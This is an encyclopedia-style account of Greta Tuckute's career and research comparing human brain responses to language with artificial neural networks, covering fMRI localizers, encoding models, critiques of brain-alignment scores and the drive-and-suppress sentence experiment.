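# Greta Tuckute: career and research on language in brains and artificial neural networks

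## Career from Copenhagen to MIT and Harvard

Greta Tuckute is a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard University who studies how people get meaning from a string of words. She measures brain activity while people read or listen and compares it with the activity inside artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of many simple connected units whose connections change strength as the program learns from examples. She is a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, and her profile there, *Greta Tuckute*, lists three research directions: mapping the brain areas that support language and working out what they do, testing whether brains and artificial networks process language on shared principles, and building networks that learn language more like humans do.

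### The language network and how researchers find it

Most of her experiments concern the language network, a set of frontal and temporal brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that respond selectively to language. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) describes the network as processing word meanings and combining words into larger structures, both in understanding and in producing language. It responds to both written and spoken sentences. Other areas analyse speech sounds, move the mouth, and follow a whole story or conversation. Researchers still disagree about whether the network's frontal and temporal parts do different things. Lipkin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is contested, but they treat the areas as one system because their activity rises and falls together.

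The full extent of the language network is also unsettled. Trafton (2026), in *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought*, reported on an MIT study of more than 700 people that found 17 further regions with a likely role in language, including some in the cerebellum and the hippocampus. Nobody yet knows what most of them contribute. Tuckute's doctoral work deals with the classic frontal and temporal areas.

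Her main tool is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly, through blood oxygenation. It is good at showing where activity happens but poor at showing exactly when. In one of her studies, most scans divided the brain into small cubes called voxels, each two millimetres across, and took a new image every two seconds. In that time, a volunteer reading at the experiment's standard pace saw four or five words.

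Locating language areas is complicated because they sit in somewhat different places in different people. If researchers align many brains to a common template and average them, a given voxel may belong to the language network in one person and to a neighbouring network in another. To avoid this, researchers can use a functional localizer, a short scan that finds a network in each person by what it responds to, rather than by anatomy alone.

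Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the standard localizer in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*. Volunteers in the scanner read twelve-word sentences, one word at a time, such as "THE SPEECH THAT THE POLITICIAN PREPARED WAS TOO LONG FOR THE MEETING". In other blocks they read twelve pronounceable nonwords, such as "LAS TUPING CUSARISTS FICK PRELL". Both conditions require looking at letters and staying awake, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The researchers subtract the response to nonwords from the response to sentences and, inside five broad masks that mark where language areas usually lie, keep the 10 per cent of voxels with the clearest difference. They treat those voxels as that person's language network for the rest of the study. To avoid circularity, they pick the voxels with one run of the scan and measure their response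 with another.

The same 24 volunteers also did a demanding task without language, remembering which squares had flashed in a grid. Their language voxels are called "selective" because activity in them did not rise during this task.

A localizer requires scanner time, and researchers cannot run one for data collected years ago. For such cases, Lipkin and colleagues, with Tuckute as second author, overlaid the localizer maps of 806 people to make an atlas of the probability that each point in a standard brain belongs to the language network. They still recommend individual scans where possible, because using regions from the atlas underestimates how strongly the language areas respond.

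### Language models

Neuroscientists can study vision or memory in animals, but they mostly can't study language that way because the communication systems of other species differ so much from human language. Language models, which are artificial neural networks trained on text, typically to predict the next word or a missing one, offered a substitute. As a model processes a sentence, its internal activity takes the form of long lists of numbers. Researchers can record all of this activity, which no one can do with a living brain.

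*Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026) describes how researchers then use machine learning to fit the numbers a language model produces for a piece of text or speech to brain scans of people who read or heard the same words. The result is an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response to a sentence from the network's internal activity. Evelina Fedorenko, who became Tuckute's doctoral adviser, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that language models have become a "candidate model organism" for language, filling some of the role in her field that mice fill in others.

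### Copenhagen: reading attention from the scalp

Tuckute is originally from Lithuania, according to the Gershman Lab's *Greta Tuckute*, and earned her bachelor's and master's degrees in Denmark. The Kempner Institute lists only the University of Copenhagen, but *Dr. Greta Tuckute*, a profile from MIT's Quest for Intelligence, also lists the Technical University of Denmark and gives her subject as molecular biomedicine, with a focus on visual attention. Her early papers are consistent with study at both universities, since one has an address at the Technical University and the record of another lists Copenhagen.

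Those papers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is fast, cheap and very noisy. In *Single-Trial Decoding of Scalp EEG under Natural Conditions*, Tuckute, Hansen and colleagues (2019) used a portable wireless system to record EEG in an ordinary office rather than a laboratory. Fifteen volunteers each looked at 690 photographs. For each volunteer, a classifier trained on the others' recordings predicted whether the person was looking at an animal or something inanimate. It was right about 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for always answering "inanimate". Tuckute helped to design the study, collect and analyse the data, and write the paper.

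In *Real-Time Decoding of Attentional States Using Closed-Loop EEG Neurofeedback* (2021), Tuckute, Hansen and colleagues tested whether a single training session could improve people's ability to stay focused. Twenty-two volunteers watched a sequence of blended images while attending to one category of picture. A program used the EEG to estimate in real time how well each person was attending to that category, and adjusted the blend in response. The team gave half of the volunteers sham feedback, in a double-blind design, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of practice.

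The decoding worked moderately well, with an error rate of 34.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among people who got real feedback, the recordings also held more information about the relevant category just before a correct response than before a wrong one. The control group showed no such difference. The study was meant to test whether the effects of the training lasted, but the team reported no conclusive evidence either way. Eleven people per group and one session were probably too few to settle the question. The project also produced a portable system with open-source code, and a method in which a program uses a person's brain activity to decide what they see next.

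Tuckute turned to language after seeing an OpenAI demonstration in 2019, while she was still a master's student. A language model received the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes and continued it fluently and coherently. She told MIT SQI she had thought that people do this constantly, "so we must know how that happens—right?" The question was still open, and she went to MIT to work on it.

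### Doctorate at MIT

Fedorenko's laboratory was well suited to the question. According to MIT's *Looking under the hood at the brain's language system*, Fedorenko finished her PhD in 2007, then developed techniques for identifying language regions in different people as a postdoctoral researcher with the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher. She joined the MIT faculty in 2019. By the time Tuckute arrived, the group had the localizer for these regions and a large, growing collection of scans, and language models were improving quickly.

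In the first years of her doctorate, Tuckute also worked with Josh McDermott, who studies hearing at MIT, on questions involving sound, speech and language. Their collaboration led to a study comparing artificial networks trained on audio with responses in the brain's auditory areas. She was still presenting both lines of work together in January 2024, when she gave a talk at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories titled *Computational models of human auditory and language processing*. The first part covered audio networks.

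While Tuckute was still a graduate student, *MIT Technology Review* put her on its list of 35 Innovators Under 35, in the artificial intelligence category. The MIT Alumni Association names her on the same list as Anna Ivanova, another MIT-trained researcher on language in brains and machines. Georgia Tech's *Anna Ivanova Among Top Innovators in 'MIT Technology Review'* (2024) dates Ivanova's selection to 2024, so Tuckute was also selected that year.

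For the study described in MIT Technology Review's award profile of Tuckute, the team measured people's brain activity as they read 1,000 sentences, then used a GPT-based model to find sentences that would raise or lower activity in the language areas. The profile presents her work as a route to better cochlear implants and brain-machine interfaces, but the study involved no implants, and those applications are a hope for the future. Tuckute describes a more modest aim in the profile, "a more precise understanding of these brain regions".

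Tuckute defended her thesis, *Characterizing Language Representations in the Human Mind and Brain*, on 6 December 2024, according to the notice from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The thesis is dated February 2025, which is why profiles give 2025 as the year of her PhD.

The thesis first examines how the language network develops, using the case of a person born without a left temporal lobe who has typical language abilities. Tuckute argues from this case that frontal language areas seem to need temporal areas on the same side of the brain to develop. This is consistent with evidence from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, that the temporal areas matter more than the frontal ones, though a single case cannot show how general the dependence is.

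The other three research chapters are about comprehension. One introduces language models as model systems and covers what makes their activity resemble the brain's. The meanings of content words matter more for this than word order and grammar. Another describes using a model to choose sentences that drive or suppress the language network. The last describes a search for the main dimensions along which the language network's responses vary, using a 7-tesla scanner, which has more than twice the field strength of the 3-tesla scanner used in the localizer studies. Much of this was joint work, and Carina Kauf, for instance, is first author of the paper on which the chapter about content words is based.

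### The Kempner fellowship at Harvard

Tuckute's next appointment on record after her doctorate is a Kempner fellowship at Harvard, which John (2025) announced on 16 July 2025 in *Announcing 2025 Kempner Institute Research Fellows*. Neither her MIT profile nor her Kempner profile lists a postdoctoral post at MIT in between. She was one of eleven early-career researchers chosen that year, in fields from robotics to the mathematics of deep learning. The fellowship lasts up to three years and provides a salary, research funds, office space and mentorship. Fellows set their own research agenda, so they have more independence than most postdoctoral researchers, who work on a professor's grant. Tuckute is also listed as a member of the laboratory of Samuel Gershman, a Harvard psychologist who builds computational models of the mind.

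Her ties to MIT have continued. The localizer paper of May 2026, written with Elizabeth Jiachen Lee, Aalok Sathe and Fedorenko, lists MIT and Harvard as affiliations and uses scans made at MIT between June 2021 and December 2022. To make the localizer faster, the team cut the time for each word from 450 to 200 milliseconds, which shortened one run from about six minutes to just over three and a half.

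The faster version picked out largely the same voxels in each of the 24 volunteers, and it separated the two conditions better because the response to sentences rose and the response to nonwords fell. Fast reading also raised the response to sentences by 43 per cent in the Multiple Demand network, a separate set of areas that become active during many effortful tasks. The volunteers always did the slow version first, so order could have affected the comparison. However, Tuckute and colleagues point out that repetition normally weakens responses, and the response to sentences grew. The fast version suits only proficient readers, so it is probably unsuitable for many children and some older adults.

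### Collaborators

Fedorenko is Tuckute's most consistent co-author, and she contributed the localizer and the idea of a distinct language network to their work. She thinks very highly of her former student. In the MIT SQI profile, she calls the drive-and-suppress study the first successful non-invasive modulation of activity in "high-level cognitive areas", though she is not an independent judge because she co-authored the study.

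McDermott contributes expertise in hearing, the stage at which speech is still sound. Kanwisher contributes a method for locating specialised regions in individual brains, which she developed for vision and Fedorenko later applied to language. Tuckute, Fedorenko and Kanwisher wrote *Language in brains, minds, and machines*, a 2024 review of language models as tools for neuroscience.

Martin Schrimpf supplied much of the method for comparing models with brains. He was first author of the 2020 preprint *Artificial neural networks accurately predict language processing in the brain*, with Tuckute and Kanwisher among the co-authors. It appeared in a journal in 2021 as *The neural architecture of language*. Schrimpf also worked on the drive-and-suppress study. Kendrick Kay, a specialist in high-field imaging who helped create a large public set of 7-tesla brain scans, worked on it too.

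Two other collaborators, Badr AlKhamissi and Klemen Kotar, work mainly on artificial neural networks. With AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, Tuckute applied the localizer idea to language models in a 2025 paper, looking for units inside a model that respond selectively to language. Kotar shares her interest in networks that learn from sound as well as text, and both were on the team behind WhisBERT, a 2023 model trained on text and audio together, with a limit of 100 million words.

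## Predicting brain activity from artificial neural networks

Much of Tuckute's research relies on encoding models. The accuracy of their predictions, which many papers call a "brain score", is one measure of brain alignment, meaning how well a network's internal activity predicts or matches measured brain responses. Researchers disagree about what a high score means.

### How an encoding model works

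Suppose a volunteer in a scanner reads several hundred sentences, one at a time. For each voxel, the scan gives one number per sentence, the size of the response. Researchers then feed the same sentences to a language model, which processes text in successive stages called layers, and record the activity of one layer. GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in several of the studies below, has 48 layers, each of which can represent a sentence as a vector of 1,600 numbers.

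The next step is to find a weight for each number in the vector, so that the weighted sum comes close to the voxel's response. There are often more weights to set than stimuli to set them with, so an ordinary regression can fit the data perfectly and still learn little except noise. Ridge regression guards against this by penalising large weights. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, used it to predict responses to sounds, and give the solution as:

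w = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here y holds one voxel's responses to the n stimuli used for fitting. X is a table of network activity, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary regression, and as λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero. For each voxel and network stage, the team tried 100 values of λ and kept the one that best predicted the voxel's response to each sound when that sound was left out of the fitting.

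The researchers then use the weights to predict responses to stimuli left out of the fitting, and correlate these predictions with the measured responses. They usually repeat this with different stimuli held out and report the best-performing layer.

Even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1, because a person's response to the same sentence varies from one reading to the next, and people differ from one another. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variation. If a model's predictions correlate with the measurements at 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.6, the normalised score is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5. Squaring both correlations converts them to variance explained, the share of the variation in the signal that the model accounts for. That gives 0.09 out of a possible 0.36, or a quarter. Researchers can therefore report the same result as 50 per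 cent or 25 per cent, depending on whether they use correlation or variance explained.

Research teams estimate the ceiling in different ways. Some measure how well other people's brain responses predict a given person's. Tuckute and her co-authors on the audio study instead measured how consistent each voxel's responses were across three scans, and corrected for noise in both the predictions and the measurements. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare directly.

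### Language models and next-word prediction

The study that brought this method to wide attention in language research was by Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*. Tuckute was one of three authors credited with equal contributions, and helped to design the research, carry it out, analyse the data and write the paper. Earlier studies had typically compared one or a few models with a single set of recordings. This team compared 43 models with three sets, none of them collected for the purpose:

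| Recordings | People | Material | Noise ceiling (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages | 0.32 |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, reading | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences | 0.17 |
| fMRI, listening | 5 | Stories of about five minutes | 0.20 |

The models ranged from simple word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, to transformers, which adjust each word's representation to its context and underlie current language models. For each model, the team fitted a regression on 80 per cent of the material, tested it on the rest, and repeated this five times. GPT2-XL did best overall. It came close to 100 per cent of the ceiling on both reading datasets but reached only 32 per cent on the stories.

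The models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles also tended to be better at predicting brain responses, with a correlation of 0.44 across models. Scores on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, showed no such relationship. Models that matched the brain well also predicted how long about 180 people took to read each word of a story. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction as a means of extracting meaning.

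They were surprised that models did fairly well before any training, when their weights were still random. Untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling across the three datasets. The team suggested that the transformer's architecture might itself resemble something in the brain, and that evolution might similarly have given the human cortex a structure that makes language quick to learn.

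These results are less decisive than "nearly 100 per cent" suggests. The ceiling for the best dataset was a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to only about a tenth of the raw variance in the voxels. The correlation of 0.44 across models accounts for about a fifth of the variance in their scores, and the models differed in many ways besides their skill at prediction. The team acknowledged that it had used ready-made models, and that retraining many models on many tasks to separate these factors was too expensive.

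### Audio networks and the auditory cortex

In the audio study, Tuckute and colleagues could control more of these factors. They gathered nine publicly available networks, built for jobs such as transcribing speech or captioning sounds, and trained ten of their own. For these ten, they trained each of two architectures five times, once for each of four tasks (recognising words, speakers, everyday sounds and musical genres) and once on the first three tasks together. The brain data came from two earlier experiments, in which 8 and 20 people heard the same 165 two-second natural sounds. The team fitted the regression on 83 sounds and tested it on the other 82, repeating this for ten random splits.

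The team compared every network with a standard model of the auditory cortex, a hand-designed bank of filters that respond to patterns of frequency and timing. Fifteen of the 19 networks predicted brain activity better than the filter model did. Middle stages best predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, while deeper stages best predicted activity in the surrounding areas. When the team scrambled the learned weights within each stage but kept the architecture the same, every network predicted brain activity less well than the filter model, and the match between stages and regions disappeared.

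Three public speech recognition systems, DeepSpeech2, Wav2Vec2 and S2T, predicted brain responses worse than all of the team's main networks. One possible reason is that engineers often train such systems on clean speech and use a separate program to handle background noise. To test the effect of noise, Tuckute and colleagues retrained their own word and speaker networks on clean speech. Predictions got worse for both architectures and both tasks, in both groups of listeners. Training in noise improved predictions even for responses selective for music and pitch.

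The training task also affected which brain responses a network predicted best. Networks trained on speech tasks best predicted responses selective for speech, while those trained to recognise everyday sounds, including many musical instruments and genres, best predicted responses selective for music and pitch. These networks were trained on identical recordings and differed only in the labels they learned to produce. This makes it plausible that the auditory cortex's specialisation comes partly from the tasks it performs, though the team notes that unsupervised learning might produce the same pattern.

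Most of the networks explained between 60 and 75 per cent of the explainable variance. The team also compared the pattern of similarities among sounds in each network with the pattern in the brain. This second measure gave the same general picture, but all the networks scored far below the ceiling. The two measures agreed only weakly on which network stage best matched which brain region, so the correspondence is coarse.

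### Word meaning and word order

In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) examined what allows language models to predict the language network's activity by altering sentences in controlled ways. ("ANN" stands for artificial neural network.) They fitted an encoding model to GPT2-XL's activity for intact versions of the 627 sentences from the reading dataset. They then gave GPT2-XL an altered version of each held-out sentence and tested how well its activity predicted the brain's response to the original.

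| What GPT2-XL received | Example | Correlation with brain response |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen | 0.35 |
| Paraphrase | conserving regional vegetation that provides pollen is of the utmost importance for beekeepers | 0.31 |
| Content words only | it is beekeeper's interest conserve local plants produce pollen | 0.28 |
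| Words in reverse order | pollen produce that plants local conserve to interest beekeeper's every in is it | 0.27 |
| Nouns only | it beekeeper's interest plants pollen | 0.21 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | artisanal honey-making emphasizes quality and character over quantity and consistency | 0.11 |
| Function words only | in every to that | 0.06 |
| Unrelated sentence | mosquitos are thin small flying insects that emit a high-pitched sound | 0.01 |

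Reversing the whole sentence lowered the score by about a quarter, while removing the content words lowered it by more than four fifths. When the team scrambled sentences so that words that belong together ended up far apart, the score fell by only 16 to 20 per cent. The overall pattern held when they fitted the encoding model on damaged sentences too, so it doesn't arise merely from fitting the model on intact sentences and testing it on damaged ones.

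Kauf and colleagues connect the result to the idea that the language system's purpose is to extract meaning. However, the experiment changed only the language model's input, while the volunteers always read intact sentences. The scans also provided only one response per voxel for each sentence. The brain may follow word order closely in ways that such a measurement misses or that GPT2-XL does not capture. The score of 0.35 for intact sentences is slightly above the estimated ceiling of 0.32, so these ceilings are only approximate.

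### The case for language models as models of the language network

*Language in brains, minds, and machines*, a 2024 review by Tuckute, Kanwisher and Fedorenko in the *Annual Review of Neuroscience*, uses findings like these to argue that language models resemble the human language system in some ways. Until recently only humans could produce and understand language, and now language models do so too, which is a reason to expect a resemblance. Because similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar machinery, the review also draws on evidence from inside both systems. This evidence comes from encoding studies and from decoding studies, which work in the opposite direction and recover what a person read or heard from brain activity. The review concludes that models represent linguistic information similarly enough to humans for both methods to work relatively well.

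The argument also depends on models differing in architecture, training and skill. Researchers can then ask which of these properties a model needs to match the brain. If the answers are correct, a language model can serve as the "model organism" that Fedorenko has in mind.

This is a claim about partial similarity. The same three authors had already written the 2021 paper with Schrimpf, which acknowledged that nobody knew which parts of a model correspond to which parts of the language network. It also called for recordings in which people see each sentence many times, since most language datasets present each sentence only once. Tuckute's audio paper adds that a regression uses whatever features of a network help it to predict and ignores the rest, so a network can score well even if much of it is unlike the brain. Even the helpful features need only correlate with those in the brain on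 the stimuli tested.

### What does brain alignment show?

Critics have mainly questioned whether good prediction shows that models and brains represent language similarly. In *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023) surveyed more than 30 studies that used 10 datasets and 8 measures. They judged the evidence for structural similarity to be ambiguous, but expressed "cautious optimism" because larger and better models tended to score higher.

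Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues made a more damaging critique in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), which reanalysed the three datasets from the 2021 study. Idan Blank, one of the paper's senior authors, was also second author on the 2021 study. One problem is how researchers choose the held-out sentences. Because fMRI signals change slowly, neighbouring sentences in a passage produce similar responses regardless of their content. If a random split puts one sentence in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, a model can score well using only the fact that the two are neighbours.

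To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built features that encoded only which passage a sentence came from and how close it was to the others, with no linguistic information. With random splits, these features predicted the reading data better than GPT2-XL. They also accounted for 82 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 63 per cent in the other. When the team held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed.

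With whole passages held out, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98 to 100 per cent of what untrained GPT2-XL could predict in the reading data. This explains the surprising success of untrained models and removes most of the support for the idea that the transformer architecture is inherently brain-like. It also brings the language results closer to the audio results, where scrambled networks did poorly.

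Length, position and fixed word vectors together accounted for 81 per cent of trained GPT2-XL's success in predicting brain activity in one experiment and 90 per cent in the other. Adding word senses and syntax raised these figures to 90 and 98 per cent. On the surface-electrode data, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 82 per cent. On the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

The critique also applies to the experiment with damaged sentences, which Feghhi and colleagues list among those that used random splits. Content words indicate which passage a sentence comes from, while word order mostly does not, so random splits could have exaggerated the importance of content words. Consistent with this, replacing a sentence with another from the same passage lowered the score by only 13 per cent, although about half of the sentences in that condition had stayed in place in the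 main analysis. Still, the reanalysis with whole passages held out also found that word meanings contributed much more than syntax. The main conclusion of Kauf and colleagues therefore looks sound, though their exact numbers look unreliable.

Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small, and that language models might pull further ahead of simple features with many hours of data from each person. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, came closer to that, using data from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They compared 97 representations of the text, from fixed word vectors to the layers of several language models, and tested them on stories held out from the fitting. The basic finding held on this better data. GPT-2 layers predicted brain activity best, and the correlation between next-word prediction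 and brain prediction was 0.85, much stronger than in 2021.

Antonello and Huth also measured how useful each representation was for predicting all the others, a sign of how much general linguistic information it held. This correlated with brain prediction as strongly as next-word prediction did, at 0.86. As a deliberately absurd comparison, they measured how well each representation predicted the internal activity of an English-to-German translation system, and found a correlation of 0.78 with brain prediction. If the next-word result showed that the brain's goal is to predict the next word, this result would show that its goal in listening to English is to translate it into German, which none of the volunteers spoke fluently. A more sensible reading is that rich linguistic features help with many tasks, including predicting brain activity.

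Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. Its last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but the layers 60 to 80 per cent of the way through the network best predicted brain activity. In the smaller version of GPT-2, the last layer explained nothing in any part of the cortex that the ninth of its 12 layers did not already explain. Antonello and Huth stress that none of this is evidence against the brain predicting upcoming words. It may well do so, but encoding scores can't establish that it does.

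A further objection is that ordinary text rarely separates structure from word meaning, since sentences with similar words tend to mean similar things. In a 7-tesla fMRI study published in *eLife*, researchers used sentences designed to separate the two, and transformers did poorly on them. This is a problem for any claim that transformers combine words into sentence meanings as the brain does, though less of a problem for the narrower claim that they represent word meanings in a brain-like way.

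Another objection to the approach is that language models learn from far more text than any person could. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 on between one million and one billion words. A model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters in ten years, predicted fMRI responses almost as well as the models with more training. Brain alignment therefore does not seem to require more language than a person encounters. Critics include this study among those that used random splits, so it would be worth repeating with whole passages held out.

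More recent evidence supports the finding but weakens the original explanation for it. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports on people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. In all three languages, transformers predicted activity in the classic language regions and well beyond them. Alignment varied across the models' layers, but neither surprisal (the negative log probability of a word) nor a measure of how much each layer compresses its information followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that alignment is more robust than previously thought, but less informative about whether brains and models compute in the same way. They raise the possibility that the scores mainly reflect word meanings that models and brains share.

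More scores of the same kind are unlikely to settle the question. In the audio paper, Tuckute and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which researchers use a model to predict which stimuli will produce very high or very low responses, then check those predictions in the scanner. Tuckute used this approach for language in the drive-and-suppress experiment.

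## Which sentences activate the language network, and how it is organised

Neuroscientists had already done this harder test in vision, using artificial networks to make images that changed activity in monkeys' visual areas in predicted ways. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*.

### The drive-and-suppress experiment

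Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences from sources such as newspapers, web pages and transcribed speech. Each sentence appeared once, for two seconds, with a four-second gap before the next. The researchers found each person's language network with the localizer, then averaged the responses across its voxels and across the five people to get one number per sentence. They fitted a ridge regression to predict that number from the activity of layer 22 of GPT2-XL. For held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

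This design avoids the main weakness of the older datasets, which was that neighbouring sentences came from the same passage. Each person read standalone sentences in a different random order, and every sentence had six words, so position and length could do little to improve the model's predictions.

Next, the team ran about 1.8 million sentences through the fitted model and ranked them by predicted response. It took 250 "drive" sentences from the top, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," and 250 "suppress" sentences from the bottom, such as "We were sitting on the couch." Three new people read all 500, mixed at random with the original 1,000. Four others read most of them in blocks of five sentences of the same kind, a more traditional design.

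| Test | People | Drive, compared with ordinary sentences | Suppress, compared with ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences mixed at random | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Sentences in blocks | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| Sentences made by editing, mixed at random | 2 | 57% higher | No reduction |

The scanner measures each response relative to the response to looking at a small cross, so a fall of 97.5 per cent means that the suppress sentences activated the language network barely more than the cross did. The percentages make the effect sound larger than it is, because the average response to an ordinary sentence is small compared with the variation between readings. Responses to drive sentences were about 0.27 standard deviations above those to ordinary sentences, and responses to suppress sentences were about 0.29 below.

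The model also predicted differences between individual sentences. Across all 1,500, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the average response of the three new readers. The team estimated the highest attainable correlation at 0.62 by adding simulated noise to the model's own predictions, with the noise matched to the differences between readers. The model therefore accounted for about 48 per cent of the explainable variance. For the 1,000 ordinary sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30 out of an attainable 0.39, or about 59 per cent of the explainable variance.

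The sentences in the table's last row came from a more exploratory method. The team started from a random sentence and edited it step by step, rather than searching existing text. To guide the edits, they used the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the prediction. This produced sentences that raised activity but none that lowered it. The team thinks the method probably failed to lower activity because many of the results resembled lists of words, which the encoding model had never been fitted on.

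### Surprisal and other sentence properties

To find out what the drive sentences had in common, the team measured 11 properties of every sentence. One was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model. For a sentence of n words, the team used the average:

surprisal = −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that GPT2-XL assigns to each word given the words before it. In practice the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9.

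The other ten properties were ratings from an online survey. The team recruited 3,600 people and kept the answers of 2,741, which gave about 15 ratings of each property for each sentence. The table shows how the properties correlated with the language network's response to the 1,000 ordinary sentences, averaged over ten readers.

| Property | Correlation with response | Explains variation beyond surprisal? |
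|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.30 | |
| How common the sentence seems in general | −0.41 | Yes |
| Plausibility | −0.38 | Yes |
| Grammatical correctness | −0.35 | Yes |
| How common it seems in conversation | −0.33 | Yes |
| How easy it is to picture | −0.30 | Yes |
| Content about physical objects | −0.22 | Yes |
| Content about places | −0.22 | Yes |
| Positive emotion | −0.15 | Yes |
| Content about other people's mental states | −0.05 | No |
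| Excitement | −0.03 | No |

Unusual sentences produced stronger responses, and sentences that were easy to picture produced weaker ones. The results for objects and places may reflect how easy those sentences are to picture, since the ratings overlap heavily. The near-zero result for mental states counts against claims that social content drives the language areas, and fits earlier evidence that a separate network handles reasoning about other minds.

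Responses were strongest for sentences with middling ratings for grammar and plausibility, and weaker for those rated high or low. This curved relationship is not fully described by a correlation, which assumes a straight line. Drive sentences helped to reveal the curve because they included odd sentences of a kind that is rare in ordinary text.

Tuckute and colleagues explain the curve by two opposing effects. Text has to resemble normal language enough to engage the network, which is why earlier studies found weaker responses to lists of unconnected words than to sentences. Once text passes that threshold, the response grows with the difficulty of processing it. The response is therefore weaker both for easy sentences such as "We were sitting on the couch" and for random strings of words, which offer little to put together. Between these extremes are sentences such as "Buy sell signals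 remains a particular", which MIT's *Complex, unfamiliar sentences make the brain's language network work harder* (2024) gives as an example of text that strongly activated the network. Its grammar is faulty, but a reader can still try to make sense of it. Fedorenko, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Complex, unfamiliar sentences make the brain's language network work harder, study reveals* (2024), describes the most activating sentences as having "a weird grammatical thing and/or a weird meaning".

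In her thesis, Tuckute concludes that the language network is tuned to how predictable its input is, and that this helps it extract meaning efficiently. The claim about tuning follows fairly directly from the data, but the claim about efficiency is an interpretation, because the experiment measured how strongly the network responded, not how well people understood the sentences.

### Does the experiment show control of the brain?

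The paper describes its result as "causal control" of language areas, meaning that researchers used a model to predict activity and then used those predictions to change it by choosing what people read. Any text changes brain activity, and the localizer depends on that. The new result was that a model could be used to find, among 1.8 million sentences, ones that would produce unusually high or low responses in people whose brain data was not used to train it. "Model-guided choice of sentences" would be a less striking but more exact description.

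Only seven people took part in the two main tests, and everyone in the study was a native English speaker aged between 21 and 31. The very low p-values mostly show that the effect holds across hundreds of sentences, and are much weaker evidence of how it varies between people. The increase from drive sentences was more than six times as large when they were mixed at random as when they came in blocks. The direction of the effect was the same in both designs, so the claim that the model can pick more and less activating sentences is better supported than any particular percentage.

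If unexpected sentences activate the network, researchers might have found the drive sentences by searching for high surprisal, without fitting a model to brain data. At a reviewer's request, the team tested three encoding models that used only surprisal, and they predicted responses substantially less well than the one based on GPT2-XL's internal activity. Tuckute and colleagues also argue that a language model's activity contains information about many properties at once, so searching with it can turn up sentences that no experimenter would have thought to write. The comparison is good evidence about prediction, but no participants read sentences chosen by surprisal alone, so it is unknown how strongly such sentences would have activated the network.

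General effort or attention is unlikely to be the main explanation for the language network's response to odd sentences. The pattern did not appear across the whole brain, and the Multiple Demand network, which is linked to effort, responded to the sentences much less consistently. Its noise ceiling was 0.07 in the left hemisphere and 0.27 in the right, compared with 0.56 for the language network.

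The team proposes a fairly modest medical use for sentences chosen to produce a strong response, which could help clinicians find a patient's language areas faster, for example when planning brain surgery. Standard localizers present sentences in blocks, so the 12.9 per cent increase is probably a better guide to the benefit than the 85.7 per cent one. No patients took part in the study. It has even less bearing on cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, because its volunteers read silently. The team also did not test whether any change in activity lasted after the reading.

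### Two dimensions shared between people

The drive-and-suppress study treated the language network as a single unit. The data supported this choice, because the network's five areas responded similarly to the 1,000 ordinary sentences, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.83. But averaging thousands of voxels can hide differences between them. In a 2025 preprint, *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals*, Tuckute, Lee, senior author Kendrick Kay and colleagues used a 7-tesla scanner to look for finer structure.

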